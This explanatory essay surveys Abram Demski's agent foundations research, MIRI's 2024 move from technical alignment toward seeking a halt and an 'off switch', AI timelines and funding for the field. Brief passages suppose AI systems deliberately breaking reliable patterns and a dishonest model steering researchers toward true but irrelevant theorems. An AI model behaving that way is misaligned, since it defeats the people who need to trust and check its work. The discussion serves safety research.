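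In one decision problem, smoking is harmless, but a genetic lesion tends to cause both smoking and cancer. Causal decision theory recommends smoking to anyone who enjoys it. But someone who knows she follows the theory already expects to smoke whether or not she has the lesion. She therefore can't believe that the population's statistics apply to her, so the beliefs the problem assigns her don't match what would happen. Demski calls such a problem miscalibrated for that agent, and thinks it unfair to fault a theory for a bad answer when the problem supplies inaccurate beliefs.

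His other main example has two transparent boxes. Omega always fills the small one with money, but fills the large one only if it predicts that you would take only the large box after seeing it full. You see that both are full. Agents who follow causal or evidential decision theory would take both, so Omega never fills the large box for them. Agents who follow UDT would take only the large box, so they get more money.

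Whether this is a fair test depends on how one treats Omega's prediction, in which it imagines you looking at a full box. *Coherent Care* offers two standards. Under the first, your beliefs only have to match the true probabilities given what you observe, and the test is fair and UDT wins. Under the second, your beliefs have to be right every time someone consults your decision procedure, even in Omega's imagination, so you would have to know that the full box in front of you might be imaginary. An agent that updates and knows this can also see a reason to leave the small box. Demski prefers the first standard because it seems to cover more problems, but he could imagine concluding that the two are equally general.

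He also acknowledges that UDT needs a prior, which a decision problem does not supply. It isn't clear which mathematical truths a real agent's prior should contain. The problem is worst where concepts change from one decision to another, which Demski expects to happen between people and AI systems. He suggests that an agent might keep its prior alongside its current beliefs, but he has not worked this out.

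The end of *Coherent Care* concedes more to UDT's critics. Demski argues that an agent's decisions normally serve a shared purpose, as an animal's heart and teeth do, and should not work against one another. But an agent can be unsure what it ultimately cares about. If it may care only about the world in which Omega's coin really landed heads, it can keep its $10 without working against itself. On this view, UDT is right for an agent that is certain of its values, while ordinary updating is right for one that treats every fact as bearing on them. The details are unfinished, but if they hold up, refusing Omega no longer proves that an agent is irrational, and a theory of trust can reasonably be about agents that update.

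### When one inductor should trust another

Demski has since moved in that direction. In one description of his work for MATS, he ranks familiarity with UDT above familiarity with logical induction for people who want to work with him. In another, apparently later, MATS reports that he has made perfecting decision theory a lower priority. He now wants a model slightly closer to what happens in leading AI companies. In this model, one inductor represents the progress of human science and philosophy, another represents the progress of AI, and the question is when one should trust the other.

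Both inductors update as they learn, so neither has to keep the commitments it started with. The model also focuses on the human's trust in the AI, whereas the tiling theorems mostly dealt with an agent's trust in itself.

The difficulty is finding a replacement for self-trust. An agent that uses Bayesian logical induction would adopt its own future beliefs now if it learned what they were. The human inductor has no such reason to adopt a different inductor's beliefs, and it can't repeat all of that inductor's calculations. A good track record would help, but perhaps not enough. Demski warns in his MATS description that intelligent agents can break previously reliable patterns, often deliberately. Inductors also have beliefs but no goals, so a theorem about when to accept an AI's predictions would not show when it is safe to let the AI act. The model will also need some account of values.

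The two inductors may also use different concepts. Demski had found this the murkiest part of the 2024 agenda, but he has become more hopeful about it, mostly because of *Condensation*, Eisenstat's theory of concepts. In January 2026 he wrote that researchers might soon be able to define agency, alignment and corrigibility in a mathematical framework that can handle changes in concepts.

That month he also wrote up some ideas for machine-learning research. If the theory succeeds, it should eventually produce advice for engineers who build language models. MATS describes the machine-learning work as "guessing ahead" to that advice, in the hope of making systems like today's safer sooner. Demski considers it more speculative than his main research. The guesses don't follow from any theorem, so bad experimental results would count against them more than against the theory. About a week after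 publishing the ideas, he had found one person interested in trying some experiments and had no results to report.

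## Whether the research has enough time and support

MIRI's leaders gave up on agent foundations mainly because they thought time was short. Malo Bourgon, who had recently become chief executive, explained the reasoning in MIRI's *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, about six months before the team left.

### MIRI's case for a halt

Bourgon wrote that MIRI expected AI systems smarter than humans soon, possibly within a few years, and no longer thought it likely that they would take thirty years or more. Some of the staff were more impressed than they had expected to be by OpenAI's language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They now found it more plausible that someone could build a world-destroying system with few or no new ideas about algorithms. That would be especially bad for theorists, because engineers who need no new ideas about intelligence have little reason to wait for a theory of it.

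Meanwhile, the theory was far from usable. MIRI judged that people understood vastly less about aligning such systems (getting them to pursue what people want) than they would probably need to, and that its own work had not changed this. It thought most other researchers were working on side issues or assuming the main difficulties away. Demski's later theorems do little to address this complaint because they are about idealised agents.

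MIRI therefore wanted the major governments to agree to stop progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood it far better and could keep it from reckless or malicious users. Failing that, it wanted an "off switch", the legal and technical ability to shut down a dangerous project, or the whole field, later. Until recently, a technical solution had seemed more promising to MIRI because such an agreement would be so hard to reach and enforce.

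MIRI changed its strategy partly because it had less hope of a technical solution and partly because of how people reacted to the danger in 2023. Yudkowsky's article calling for a worldwide moratorium was the most visited page on *TIME*'s website for a week. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. When Bourgon attended a US Senate forum on AI, Chuck Schumer opened it by asking everyone for their probability of doom. Even so, MIRI thought policy work "very unlikely to save us", and preferred it only because every other plan it knew of looked worse.

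*MIRI's 2024 End-of-Year Update* was blunter, stating that an extinction-level catastrophe was extremely likely unless governments acted together to suspend frontier AI research.

This comparison of two long shots depends heavily on how pessimistic one is about research. Someone answering on MIRI's side in the comments under Bourgon's update said they would have been much less keen on government intervention without the premise that nobody would solve alignment in time.

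The comparison also doesn't settle what a small team of mathematicians should do, because a halt could be the best plan for the world even if they were more useful proving theorems than lobbying. Bourgon seemed to allow for this in January, when he wrote that MIRI would continue its alignment research and expand the research team, but by June the agent foundations team was leaving MIRI.

### What people would do during a halt

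One reader of MIRI's June 2024 newsletter on LessWrong was surprised that MIRI would not even let the agent foundations team raise its own money under MIRI's legal umbrella. The reader argued that the benefit of a pause comes from using the extra time, and asked why MIRI would not sponsor people working on these problems if it believed someone had to solve them eventually.

Bourgon gave Soares and Yudkowsky's partial answer in a note. Both believe that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of intelligence. They would rather enhance human intelligence first, for example by "uploading" (running a copy of a human brain on a computer), and leave alignment to the smarter people. Soares also thought this would be easier to regulate, because officials may struggle to tell when it has become safe to resume work on AI, whereas enhancement carries far lower risks and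 its success is much easier to recognise.

The reader had already considered a version of this in which the smarter people are "superbabies", children born with enhanced intelligence. Presumably they would want as much earlier work as possible to build on. That seems right, unless the existing theory is so misguided that it would only mislead them.

Rob Bensinger, who works on communications at MIRI, replied to the reader with a four-box grid that divided work by whether it was alignment work and whether it would be valuable with or without a pause. He said MIRI was open to promising projects in all four boxes, but he thought its leaders did not have enough "aggregate hope" in agent foundations to keep supporting it. Bensinger himself considered the field's existence net positive. He accepted that a pause needs research and attributed the decision to low expectations of this one field, but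 he did not explain why they were so low. Another reader asked what sort of alignment research might belong in his grid, and nobody in the thread answered.

Another reader argued that the value of a delay is its length multiplied by the rate at which people gain insights into alignment, so a year's delay is worth little if nobody learns anything during it. The same reader accepted that working only on a pause could make sense if the pause were nearly complete and indefinite, as MIRI wants, because someone could restart the research later with decades to spare. If the pause were short or leaky, losing the few people who know the subject would do serious harm.

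A note to the January update records dissent inside MIRI too, from "Lisa", presumably Lisa Thiergart, whom Bourgon thanks for her thoughts on the post. She believed research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term. She also expected more from persuading AI companies and building a scientific consensus than from substantial regulation in the next one to three years. But she wanted the research to include more experiments, and she wanted MIRI to use its experience in agent foundations to produce theoretical frameworks that would help regulators, for example with safety standards. MIRI's leaders later considered giving the team a new focus and decided against it.

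A commenter under the update thought the pessimism was premature. The commenter estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original line of attack on alignment, and that many of them shared the same basic assumptions. Physicists in the late 1800s spent decades looking for the ether because they took the idea of absolute rest for granted, until Einstein dropped that assumption. Newton and Darwin also seemed to make sudden leaps. To most people, such work looks like someone "doing some weird thing over there" until it suddenly makes sense.

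The commenter chose these examples with hindsight, and people who tried something unusual and failed are forgotten. The examples therefore show that fast progress is possible, but not how likely it is. A better argument is that few people have tried. If a dozen or so people with similar assumptions fail to solve a problem, that is weak evidence that nobody can.

### How much time is left

In autumn 2023 MIRI asked most of its researchers when they expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), using the definition from a question on the forecasting site Metaculus. The median answer was nine years, or about 2032. The mean was 14.6 years, partly because one researcher answered 52 years.

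*AI 2027*, a widely read scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, puts the date much closer. In it, AI overtakes the best human AI researchers during 2027 and by the end of that year is superintelligent, meaning far better than people at almost every intellectual task.

The poll and the scenario use different milestones, so their dates aren't directly comparable. But superintelligence requires more capability than most definitions of AGI, and in the scenario it arrives about four years after MIRI's poll, less than half the median wait that MIRI's researchers expected. The scenario may be wrong, and some of its authors expected AI to take longer.

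If the scenario is about right, MIRI was correct that time was short, and if anything not worried enough. A team that continued in mid-2024 and trusted the poll's median could have planned on about eight years of work, but under the scenario it would now have about one year left. Over the past two years, Demski and his students proved their first tiling theorems for idealised agents. At that speed, a theory that engineers could use by 2028 is very unlikely.

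Short timelines are also bad for MIRI's alternative, because governments need time to negotiate a treaty and more time to work out how to enforce it. Short timelines therefore lower the chances of both plans, and we can't tell from that alone which plan's chances fall more.

### Whether AI can speed up the theory

The theory may advance faster than it has over the past two years, because AI has become better at mathematics. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI now proves major open theorems, so it could presumably also help with a less-studied subject such as tiling.

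Demski has noticed the difference in his own work. The Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE) quotes him in its account of its spring 2026 seminar. He said Claude 4.8, an Anthropic model, was "over some sort of tipping point" for him, and he felt he could now "just keep going and keep making progress". At the start of 2025 he was apparently still complaining about phony mathematics.

AFFINE's organisers agree that models have become very good at precisely stated problems with a clear way to check the answer. They don't expect this to be enough, because they think the field still lacks the right concepts and can't yet state its central problems satisfactorily. They expect AI to keep improving fastest at work inside an existing framework, because developers can most easily reward good performance there. It is also hard to judge intellectual work that you couldn't have done yourself. So the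 organisers expect the bottleneck to be people who "actually get the problem" and can find the right questions.

Demski's theorems suggest that the organisers have a point. A computer could check every line of the UDT 1.1 proof, but the check would not reveal how little the result shows about trust. In his description of the work for MATS, Demski looks for applicants who can make this kind of judgement. He says an applicant's fit is roughly philosophical skill times mathematical skill, and that a deep mathematician with no philosophy might struggle to see which assumptions and theorems are useful.

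But a lot of the remaining work is well specified. Someone could ask a model to repair the incomplete proof that an agent's errors shrink to zero as it learns, or to find how far one can weaken the assumption that a self-modification changes only one response. The conjecture that some form of UDT 1.0 tiles for limited reasoners is less precise, but a model could quickly try many versions of it. This help would leave Demski more time for questions such as how to handle people and AI systems with different concepts, where it isn't yet clear what to try to prove.

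AFFINE's organisers also have a stake in this prediction, since their seminar teaches people to find questions. The prediction could fail if models learn to do that too, and a model that beat top experts at virtually everything would surely be good at it. But people would then need to decide whether to trust the model's choice of questions, and the theory is supposed to help with that kind of decision.

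Bensinger raised a similar worry in 2024 while criticising a plan to have AI systems do alignment research in a hurry. He doubted that any AI is both "dumb enough to be safe" and smart enough to be a great help. Even if one existed, people might have only weeks or months to check whether it was honest and its answers were right. Formal proofs avoid part of this problem because a dishonest model can't get a false theorem past a sound proof checker, though it could still lead researchers to a true theorem that doesn't matter.

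### Who pays for the research now

AI help is of little use if nobody is left who can direct it. A reader of MIRI's newsletter had made this point in an unsent open letter, which argued against closing the team because the field should be ready for a period when AI could assist with the research. After talking with the team, the reader decided that its members would be better off in an organisation of their own, where they could raise money independently, control their budget and choose their own agendas "rather than being crammed into an org which was not hopeful about their work".

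Another commenter saw an advantage for both sides, since MIRI could take more political risks and the researchers could approach donors who disliked MIRI's politics. The reader who had written the letter was already helping to arrange fiscal sponsorship, in which an existing charity receives and manages a project's money. Sponsorship looked likely to work for most of the individuals, but the team had not agreed on a leadership structure or a common agenda.

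Demski has been reasonably well supported since then. MATS lists him as a research scientist at AFFINE. In January 2026 he reported that grants and donations had funded his research in 2025 and would fund it through 2026 and somewhat beyond. He was also asking for donations towards 2027 on Manifund, a crowdfunding site that a reader of *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* had suggested in 2024 because American donors could deduct their gifts from their taxes. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, AI overtakes the best human AI researchers in 2027.

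AFFINE is small. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists two grants to it from the donor Jaan Tallinn, $165,000 for technical research and $79,000 for algorithm design. In 2024, one of Demski's readers put a full alignment researcher's salary at $10,000 a month. At that rate, the combined $244,000 would pay two people for a year.

In the same round, the fund recommended $202,000 for James Payor's research and $593,000 for the Eisenstat Research Program, evidently Sam Eisenstat's, whose mathematics Demski relies on. Together with AFFINE's grants, these come to just over $1 million, about 3% of the $34.33 million the fund recommended in total. Some other recipients may do related theory, so the field's share was probably a little larger. The fund recommended $1,607,000 for MIRI, but MIRI could collect $1,392,000 of that only by raising matching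 donations elsewhere.

MIRI is also one of two charities that each receive half of Eisenstat's grant on the programme's behalf. So about a year after its leaders decided against hosting the agent foundations team with separate funds, MIRI was willing to handle money for closely related theory. Soares and Bourgon were among the six evaluators for the fund's main track, which contributed $251,000 to Eisenstat's total. The published figures don't show what either recommended. The fund's process favours projects that at least one evaluator is excited about, so these grants don't show that the evaluators as a group were convinced.

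It is harder to say how the rest of the team has fared since becoming independent. The fund's 2025 list doesn't name Garrabrant, though he may well have other support.

AFFINE has put much of its effort into finding new people. Its first seminar ran from 28 April to 28 May 2026 at a château in Hostačov, in the Czech Republic, with thirty participants and Demski among the mentors. According to the organisers' appeal on Manifund, *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment*, a private funder paid for the month, but they still needed money for an eleven-month fellowship afterwards. In *Applications open for the Online wing of the AFFINE Superintelligence Alignment Seminar*, Mateusz Bagiński and Grace Roberts opened the event to remote participants after an influx of applications.

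The organisers did not ask for results because they wanted participants to spend a month thinking about the whole problem of alignment, without starting on the parts that would produce a quick paper. At first the participants didn't believe this and tried to work out what the organisers secretly wanted. Good mentors are scarce, so an app let people offer to explain topics to one another, and most of the learning happened that way. Some participants wanted careers in governance or public communication. The organisers first saw this as a flaw, but these participants later said the month was much more useful to them than events about governance.

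A month after the seminar, participants rated their willingness to recommend it at 9.1 out of 10 and its effect on their understanding of alignment at 8.6. The organisers rightly warn against taking such numbers seriously. People who have just spent a month in a château with new friends tend to rate the experience highly. It will take years to find out whether the seminar produces researchers, which is a problem if the short timelines are correct.

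Bagiński has announced that the next seminar is due to take place in southern Portugal in January 2027. AFFINE would eventually like to run a hub that supports several research organisations. For now, its three core organisers have asked donors on Manifund for two months' pay at the minimum wage so they can plan the next events.

Established researchers meet at an annual conference at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. *Agent Foundations 2025 at CMU* invited 30 to 40 people for five days in March 2025. Possible topics included updateless decision theory, embedded agency and reasoning with limited resources. *Announcing Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU* says the organisation Iliad planned the third conference in the series for about 35 people in March 2026. Space was limited, so the similar numbers don't mean that interest had stopped growing.
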